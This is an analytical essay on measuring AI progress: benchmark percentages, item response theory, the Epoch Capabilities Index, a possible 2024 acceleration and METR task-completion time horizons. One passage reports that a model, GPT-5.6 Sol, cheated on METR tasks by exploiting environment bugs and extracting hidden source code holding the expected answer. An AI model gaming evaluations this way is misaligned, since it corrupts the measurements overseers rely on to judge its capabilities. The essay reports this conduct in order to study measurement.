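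The percentage on this benchmark still has the weaknesses of a score over a mixed collection of tasks. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum). Adamczewski and Bloom say that one new insight might conceivably solve all seven, which would add 10 points, though they would be surprised. Three other tasks ask whether 5, 6 or 7 is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Proving any one of these answers would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could complete all three tasks. A score of 100% may also be unreachable, because some conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

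Epoch AI has another set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which programs check the answers. Its makers estimate that between 10 and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so the highest possible score would be between 60 and 90%. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states the terms in advance: each problem gets four runs, each run has a fixed set of tools and can output up to a million tokens, and a mathematician must confirm a solution before it enters the main chart. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests that such problems may not suit a simple accuracy score but can each serve as a case study.

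The solved Erdős problems will gradually become test questions with known answers as their solutions are published. Of the models Epoch AI had tested by 29 October, all those with public training cutoffs had cutoffs no later than June 2026, before any of the solutions existed. Later models may have been trained on the proofs. Epoch AI's remedy is to remove the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained on data up to the end of October, at most 51 of the 68 problems would remain, and those are probably the harder ones.

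## Statistical models that put many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark has units of known size, but researchers can try to work out the units by comparing many benchmarks. When the same AI models take an easy test and a hard one, the results show how far apart the tests are in difficulty and how sharply each one separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical model can use this information to place all the AI models and tests on one scale. If this works, an AI model's position on the scale no longer depends on how many easy or hard tasks a benchmark's makers included.

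### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) does this for individual tasks. In its simplest version, which Sun and colleagues used for their difficulty axis, each test-taker has one number for ability, *θ*, and each task has one number for difficulty, *b*. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

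Elo ratings in chess use the same formula with a different unit. If two players have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)). In IRT, the task takes the place of the opponent, and a model "wins" by solving it. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

Both formulas are versions of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength *s* and sets the odds that player 1 beats player 2 at *s*₁ to *s*₂. Doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. The strengths therefore form a ratio scale of winning odds. Their logarithms, which are the abilities in the IRT formula, form an interval scale.

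This is the best argument for the approach. Suppose Model A has an ability of 1 and Model B an ability of 0:

| Task difficulty | A's success rate | B's success rate | A's lead in points | A's odds divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 88% | 7 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 15 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 2.7 |

A's lead could be anywhere from 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on which tasks the makers chose. But the ratio of the odds is the same in every row, so each row gives the same estimate of the gap in ability. If real results followed this pattern, the choice of tasks would affect how precisely we could measure the gap, but not its size.

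Tasks also differ in discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The two-parameter version of IRT allows for this by multiplying the gap between ability and difficulty by a slope *a*, so the chance of success depends on *a*(*θ* − *b*). One more unit of ability then improves the odds by different amounts on different tasks, but the ratios between models' leads stay the same. If one model's lead over a second, measured in log-odds, is twice the second's lead over a third on one task, it is twice as large on every task. These ratios are enough to compare the pace of progress in two periods.

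*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) applied a two-parameter IRT model to a new 820-problem benchmark from Meta. The study tested 53 combinations of AI models and reasoning settings, with five language models as graders. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable answer in 2.3% of attempts. A plain average counted these attempts as wrong and ranked that setting below the next-highest one, while the IRT model treated them as missing and ranked it above. The average scores given by the graders differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, which the IRT model also corrected for.

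But Patel and colleagues also report that IRT produced the same ranking as plain averages. When every AI model attempts nearly every task, the two methods usually give the same order. IRT is more useful when AI models have taken different tests.

### Stitching benchmarks together

Most AI models have taken only a few of the well-known benchmarks, and testers often publish only a total score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treated each benchmark as if it were a single task that a model can partly complete. Their equation is

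score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C*_m is the capability of AI model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b is the benchmark's slope. The link function *σ* turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, compares the benchmarks to chess puzzles, which can have Elo ratings as players do.

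On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 27% puts it 1 unit below that level, and a score of 88% puts it 2 units above. Going from 50% to 88% therefore takes twice as large a gain in capability as going from 27% to 50%. If the slope is 2, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% correspond to −0.5, 0 and +1, because the same difference in capability produces a larger difference in score.

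A benchmark's slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a narrow spread makes a benchmark very sensitive near one level of capability, while a wide spread covers more models but separates similar ones less well.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulties. Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. Its capability is 2 units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 1 unit below that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. If a newer model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. That puts it 3 units above the easy benchmark, where its predicted score is 95%, even if it was never tested on it. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties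 and slopes together by looking for the values whose predictions come closest to the actual scores.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They estimated 253 numbers from these scores, about five scores per number. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors work there.

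### A steady climb, then a faster one

On the resulting scale, the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's improvement is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The equation contains no dates, so this steady rise is not built into it.

The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model can usually complete (*R*² = 0.85). GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but with only about ten models, the close fit could easily be luck. The pooled scale therefore predicts something beyond the scores that went into it, and does so better than a typical single benchmark. Because time horizons also come from test tasks, this is not evidence about the value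 of AI at work.

A single straight line may not describe the trend best. When Ho and colleagues let the line bend once, it fit best with the bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, an increase by a factor of 1.95. When they included the sparser data from before 2023, the factor was about 1.7.

Researchers have used simulations to test how well this method detects a real change in the pace of AI progress. One simulation included 600 AI models spread over ten years, with capability rising steadily until 2027 and twice as fast after that. The difficulty of the 30 simulated benchmarks rose steadily throughout. Each model took a quarter of the benchmarks, and random noise was added to the scores. The method then estimated the models' capabilities from these scores, searched for a bend in the trend, and flagged an acceleration if the slope had increased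 by more than a set factor.

With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. But when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose we initially put the chance that progress has doubled in pace at 20%, and suppose the method never misses a real doubling. An alarm then raises that chance to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. In the real data, the increase was 1.95-fold, just short of their twofold threshold.

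### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same method to publish regularly updated estimates, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A mid-2026 version used Epoch AI's results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI rescaled the estimates to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models scored 1.81 and 2.65 units in the original paper, so one unit is about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

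These are some of the values from an edition with data up to about the start of September 2026:

| AI model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
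| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The index clearly separates the models of 2023 from those of 2026, but it does not show whether Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, because their intervals almost coincide. In the same edition, Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at the faster rate.

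Epoch AI says that an ECI value means nothing by itself, but differences between values are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, so a steeper trend would indicate faster progress. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. When it launched the ECI, for example, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponded to exponential growth in time horizons.

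### Where the equal units come from

Whether two ten-point gains are equal depends on the link function. Ho and colleagues chose the S-shaped logistic curve, the usual choice in IRT, and also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The table shows the size of three gains on one benchmark under each function, counting the gain from 27% to 50% as 1 unit.

| Gain in score | Logistic curve | Straight line |
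|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2 | 1.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Going from 88% to 95% is about as large an advance as going from 27% to 50% under the logistic curve, but less than a third as large under the straight line. The two versions fitted the scores almost equally well, with an *R*² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which is right.

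We could stretch any part of the capability scale and bend each benchmark's curve to match without changing any predicted score. The equation rules this out by requiring every benchmark's curve to have the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that requirement, we could use the scores to rank the models but not to measure the distances between them.

Benchmarks are unlikely to meet the requirement exactly. A benchmark with a cluster of easy tasks and a cluster of hard ones would have a curve with two steps. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives a starting score of about 25% instead of 0%, and faulty tasks can stop scores from reaching 100%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge these floors and ceilings, but their basic equation runs from 0% to 100% for every benchmark.

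A defender of the index can reply that the shape of the curve matters much less when there are many benchmarks. The two curves disagree mainly near 0% and 100%, and if the benchmarks cover a wide range of difficulty, most models will score near the middle on at least some of them. The choice of curve is then unlikely to change the overall picture of progress from 2023 to 2026, though it could change the relative sizes of the gaps between successive releases.

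This reply is convincing for the middle of the scale but less so for the top. Few models have scored well on the newest benchmarks, so most results on them lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their method overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks.

Even if the statistical model fit perfectly, its units would be equal only as measures of success on benchmark tasks. Bond and Lang linked school test scores to the pupils' later education, but the ECI has no comparable link to an outcome outside testing.

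### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI has repeatedly found that the index began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration starting in April of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that the estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

The bend could come partly from the many new benchmarks that appeared at about the same time. Their makers wanted to distinguish between the leading models, and many of the tests focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest.

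A change in the tests could produce a bend even if general capability grows steadily. Suppose that general capability is the average of two skills, reasoning and knowledge. Until 2024, both rise by 1 unit a year. After that, reasoning rises by 2 units a year and knowledge stays the same, so the average still rises by 1 unit a year. But if the older benchmarks test both skills equally and the newer ones test only reasoning, the measured pace will double in 2024.

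Errors in the slopes could have a similar effect. Suppose two models are half a unit apart and score 38% and 62% on a new benchmark with a true slope of 2. If the fitting procedure estimates the slope at 1, it will place the models a full unit apart. Underestimating the slopes of newer benchmarks would therefore exaggerate recent progress. The procedure used by Ho and colleagues includes a penalty on large values, which could make the slope estimates too low.

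Newer benchmarks seem to discriminate more sharply. Those released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and about twice as steep when fitted without the penalty. This is consistent with the suspicion that the bend comes from the tests, but does not confirm it. The tasks in newer benchmarks may be more similar in difficulty, and steeper slopes do not create a bend if the procedure estimates them correctly.

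Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares the index with three other measures. For each one, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked which best predicted the next six months of results.

| Measure | What goes into it | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Total scores on many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR time horizon, as a logarithm | Results on tasks that people have timed | Yes |
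| Combined maths index | Results on individual questions from several maths benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Results on one benchmark of machine-learning code | No |

Across the three measures on which progress sped up, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact shape of the trend.

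The maths index is the most useful of these checks. It fits a two-parameter IRT model to individual questions instead of fitting one curve to each benchmark. All of its questions are about mathematics, so a shift from knowledge tests to reasoning tests is less likely to explain its bend. But it combines an older benchmark, MATH Level 5 from 2021, with newer and harder ones such as FrontierMath. MATH Level 5 has a shallower slope than the newer tests in the ECI, so combining them could still cause some of the bend. METR's measure also combines sets of short and long tasks, and might bend for a similar reason.

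WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, and there are three possible explanations. The bends may come from joining old benchmarks to new ones, which would not affect a single benchmark like WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that recent training has not focused on working under WeirdML's conditions, which allow models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A bend would also be hard to detect because there is only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

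Models released at the same time provide some further evidence. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had an ECI of 142.7, while the best model without reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 135.2. Their 90% intervals do not overlap. At 6 points a year, models without reasoning would have needed more than a year to close the gap. Changes in the available benchmarks over time cannot by themselves explain a gap between two models from the same month, but choosing tests that favour reasoning could have widened it.

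Progress in mathematics and coding therefore probably sped up in 2024, but the size of the change is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates a speedup of 90% from the ECI but only 40%, starting in October, from METR's time horizons. There is little evidence about other kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that mathematics and programming are well suited to training by trial and error because computers can easily check the answers, and that progress on tasks without such checks may not have accelerated as much.

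### Whether the distortions cancel out

Averaging over many benchmarks removes errors that are independent of one another, but not errors that they share. Lizka Vaintrob doubts that the major distortions cancel, because the same pressures affect which benchmarks people create. Her guess that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only three pieces of evidence does not require them to be near-copies. If the errors of *n* benchmarks are equally large and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

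*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent benchmarks. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 3. With 1,000 benchmarks and the same correlation, it is still only 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation between these distortions, so her figure remains a guess, but the formula shows that even a modest correlation would be enough.

Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis on 100 random selections of the benchmarks. The median estimate of the pace of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that no single benchmark is responsible for the overall trend. It can't rule out a bias that most of the benchmarks share, since that bias would affect every random selection too.

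They also checked whether companies' focus on particular benchmarks inflates the results. They compared benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with benchmarks that none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which equals two to three months of progress at the average pace. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Another weakness of the ECI is that it uses total scores instead of results on individual tasks, so its weights depend partly on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, counts once in their analysis, while FrontierMath counts twice in Epoch AI's data, once for Tiers 1 to 3 and once for Tier 4. This split is reasonable because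 the tiers differ in difficulty, but it also gives more weight to mathematics.

The choice of benchmarks can change how fast progress appears to be. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, probably from a larger set of internal benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares the two versions for Anthropic's model Mythos. On Anthropic's version, Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's version put it on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic includes more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's index.

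### One capability or several

Two versions of an index would be less likely to disagree like this if all the benchmarks measured a single underlying ability. Greg Burnham tested how close the benchmarks come to doing so in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. He estimated the many missing scores from the results of similar models.

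The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All the leading benchmarks in it, from GPQA Diamond to SWE-bench Verified, had positive and fairly similar weights, so it looks like general capability. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Tests of computer use and office work had positive weights in it, while tests of vision and FrontierMath Tier 4 had negative weights. Burnham called this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

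The pattern has persisted in later models. Epoch AI also calculates indexes for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general ECI. A model with a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had a software engineering value above their general ECI. Their mathematics values were lower, though those for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of the general ECI.

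A large first component does not show that models have one general ability. Burnham describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on many different tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because their customers want them all. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

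An ECI point would mean something different in each world. In the deep world, adding benchmarks would give a better estimate of one real quantity. In the contingent world, the ECI would be closer to an average of separate skills, and how fast it rose would depend on how many benchmarks test each skill. Other studies have not settled the number of skills either. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two analyses of language models' results from 2023, one that found three factors and another that found only one.

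### The same method in schools

Education researchers have long linked tests of different difficulty, a practice they call vertical scaling. A third-grade test and a sixth-grade test can't contain all the same questions, but each can share some with the tests for neighbouring grades. Researchers use the shared questions to place pupils of all ages on one scale and measure how much they learn each year.

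Depending on the scaling method, pupils' progress seems either to level off or to speed up as they get older, and their answers to the test questions do not show which is right. The bend in the ECI is uncertain in the same way. The problem has persisted in school testing even though the data there are much better. School testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils for each, while the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred AI models, most of which have taken only a minority of the tests.

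Anyone who still has access to an AI model from 2023 can run it on a benchmark from 2026, whereas a sixth-grade pupil cannot take a new test as a third-grader. Running older models on newer benchmarks would provide more of the direct links that the ECI lacks. It would not help with benchmarks on which the older models score zero, because a zero does not show how far a model's ability is below the level the test measures. To connect those models to the newest ones, researchers would need tasks of intermediate difficulty that both old and new models sometimes solve and sometimes fail.

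## Timing people on the same tasks

Benchmark questions have no natural unit of size, so METR measures each task by the time a person needs to complete it. This lets METR measure AI models in hours instead of percentages. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, started with 170 tasks in three sets:

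- 66 single-step software actions that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from 1 minute to about 30 hours
- 7 machine-learning research tasks from a set called RE-Bench, at eight hours each

METR paid people to attempt the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in the relevant fields with about five years' experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could.

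For most tasks, METR sets the official length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the official length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Failed attempts do not count, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If the slowest people tend to give up, the official lengths of hard tasks are too short. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

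In the current procedure, each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50%), and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT formula with log *h* as the model's ability and log *t* as the task's difficulty, except that the difficulty comes from timing people instead of from the models' results.

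The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. That ratio implies a *β* of about 0.86, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.8. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
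| 1 hour | 1.8 to 1 | 64.5% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1.8 | 35.5% |
| 10 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

These chances are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR examined its results on tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of a task's difficulty for a model therefore depends on something other than its length.

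### Why hours may be a better axis

Lizka Vaintrob trusts the human-time axis more than a percentage because hours are defined independently of the test. Suppose a model completes every task of up to an hour and none that is longer. It will score 80% on a benchmark with 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, and 30% on a benchmark with 30 short tasks and 70 long ones. Its time horizon is one hour on both. Adding easy tasks raises the percentage but should not change the horizon, as long as the curve fits the data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that measuring difficulty in human time is the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

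METR still has to choose which kinds of task to include, and its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It later found that horizons also grew exponentially in other fields, but their lengths differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A "two-hour horizon" therefore means little unless we know the kind of work.

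### How fast horizons have grown

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. That time rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR has estimated the doubling time over several periods. In January, METR (2026) updated the estimates with a larger set of tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The most recent figure is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

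| Date of estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The 89-day figure is the least certain of the January estimates because it covers the shortest period and depends most on models near the top of the scale.

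In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that involved regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Such a penalty can flatten the curve, and if a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. The correction affects the trend much less than it affects individual models. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and at one doubling every 89 days there are about eight doublings in two years. Removing a third of a doubling from the end of that period would lengthen the doubling time to only about 93 days.

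Even much larger errors would leave the doubling time unchanged if they affected all tasks equally. If every official length were ten times too long, every horizon would also be ten times too long. Models would then reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than estimated, which is a year at the recent pace or nearly two years at the original one.

This partly answers Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The choice of people does matter. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. But if the people sampled are slower by the same factor on every task, that only shifts the dates at which models reach a given task length.

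Errors that vary with the length of the task are more serious, because they change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, where the task lengths were people's estimates. They suspect that the estimates were too low, especially for the easier tasks, which would widen the range of estimated lengths and make progress look faster.

### The top of the scale

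When models complete nearly all of METR's tasks, their time horizons become very uncertain, because there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%.

Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

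Cheating by models adds further uncertainty. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it scored them another way. Neither of the first two choices is clearly right, since copying an answer doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. The highest estimate is more than four doublings above the lowest, a bigger difference than a year of progress makes.

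Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off for it.

METR released new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks about a working week long. A time horizon has the advantage of a measured unit, but that advantage shrinks as the horizon depends more on estimated task lengths.

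The update also included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks with automatic checks may therefore be weak evidence of progress on tasks that need judgment, even if both would take people equally long.

### The same results as a percentage

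METR's tasks can also be scored by the fraction a model completes. A chart of that score over time looks much like METR's chart of horizons on a logarithmic axis. Each additional 6 percentage points on that score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

The spread of the tasks explains most of this. The original tasks ranged from 1 second to about 30 hours, or 108,000 seconds, which is 16.7 doublings. If METR had spread them evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain 100/16.7, or about 6%, of the tasks. A model that solved everything up to its horizon and nothing beyond it would then have a score, in percent, of

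*S* = 6 × log₂(*h*), with *h* in seconds

and so *h* = 2^(*S*/6). The horizon is the exponential of the score. A steady rise of 18 points a year and an eightfold increase in the horizon every year are the same progress on two different axes.

This does not make the exponential trend an illusion, because METR measured the human times separately, and they could have turned out to be unrelated to which tasks the models solved. The formula for *S* also depends on the mix of tasks, whereas the horizon should not. But we cannot tell from the results alone whether capability grows linearly, like the score, or exponentially, like the horizon. The same problem arises with any order-preserving rescaling.

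Human working times may grow exponentially with difficulty. In studies of how long people take to answer test questions, differences in ability and difficulty usually multiply the time taken rather than add to it. Suppose each step of difficulty doubles the time a person needs. A model that masters one more step every four months will then double its horizon in that time, even though its ability rises at a steady pace.

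Comparing Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggests that capability is not proportional to the horizon. Their 50% horizons were 293 and 719 minutes, and METR added them to its chart only two months apart. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between them would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, which seems much more plausible.

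The numbers for this pair are uncertain, and the lower bound for Opus 4.6 is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. But the same problem arises whenever a model more than doubles the previous horizon, because on this view it must add more capability than its predecessor had in total. From o1 to GPT-5, for example, the horizon rose by about 140 minutes, which is 3.5 times o1's horizon. Changing the units or the zero point would not remove the problem. We would have to either accept these conclusions or give up the idea that capability is proportional to the horizon.

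### Two charts with the same bend

Like the bend in the ECI, the 2024 bend in time horizons could come from joining different tests, in this case METR's single-step tasks and its much longer ones, so it may not independently confirm the ECI bend.

Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because they require many correct steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, its results on single-step tasks will hardly change, but its chance of completing a task with 100 independent steps will rise from 37% to 61%.

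Suppose ability rises by one unit every seven months, and each unit adds 6 points to the score while models are completing short tasks but 12 points once they reach longer ones. If we count every 6 points as one doubling of the horizon, the calculated horizon will double every seven months at first and every three and a half months later, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that the two sets do not fit together well. Changing the data so that the model passes every short task it failed *lowers* its horizon by about 25%. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. A measure of ability should not go down when a model solves more tasks, so a single curve does not describe both sets properly.

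Other evidence suggests that the join is not the whole explanation. Kwa and colleagues left out the single-step tasks and found that the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the full data since 2019. If the join had a large effect, we might expect a bigger difference, although their data ended before most of the faster growth. The timing also fits poorly, because GPT-4 already had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, well beyond the 30-second limit of the short tasks and a year before the bend.

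The agreement between the two charts is weak evidence that progress on these kinds of tasks sped up in 2024, though it may well have. If the charts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the two together would provide only as much evidence as 1.3 independent measures.

### What the hours are worth

A defender of time horizons can reply that hours matter, whether or not they are proportional to capability, because employers pay for labour by the hour. A manager who knows that a model completes half of the self-contained programming jobs that take a newcomer a day can decide which jobs to give it without a theory of intelligence. If the model can take on jobs twice as long next year, that changes what the manager can delegate.

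This is a good reason to report horizons, but the hours apply to tasks like METR's. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar pace on both.

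Success on real work can also vary widely for reasons other than task length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

Even for METR's own tasks, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a model can do. With the same curve as before, a model whose horizon rises from two hours to four would improve as follows:

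| Human time for the job | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0.7 |
| 1 hour | 64.5% | 76.7% | 12.2 |
| 2 hours | 50.0% | 64.5% | 14.5 |
| 8 hours | 23.3% | 35.5% | 12.2 |

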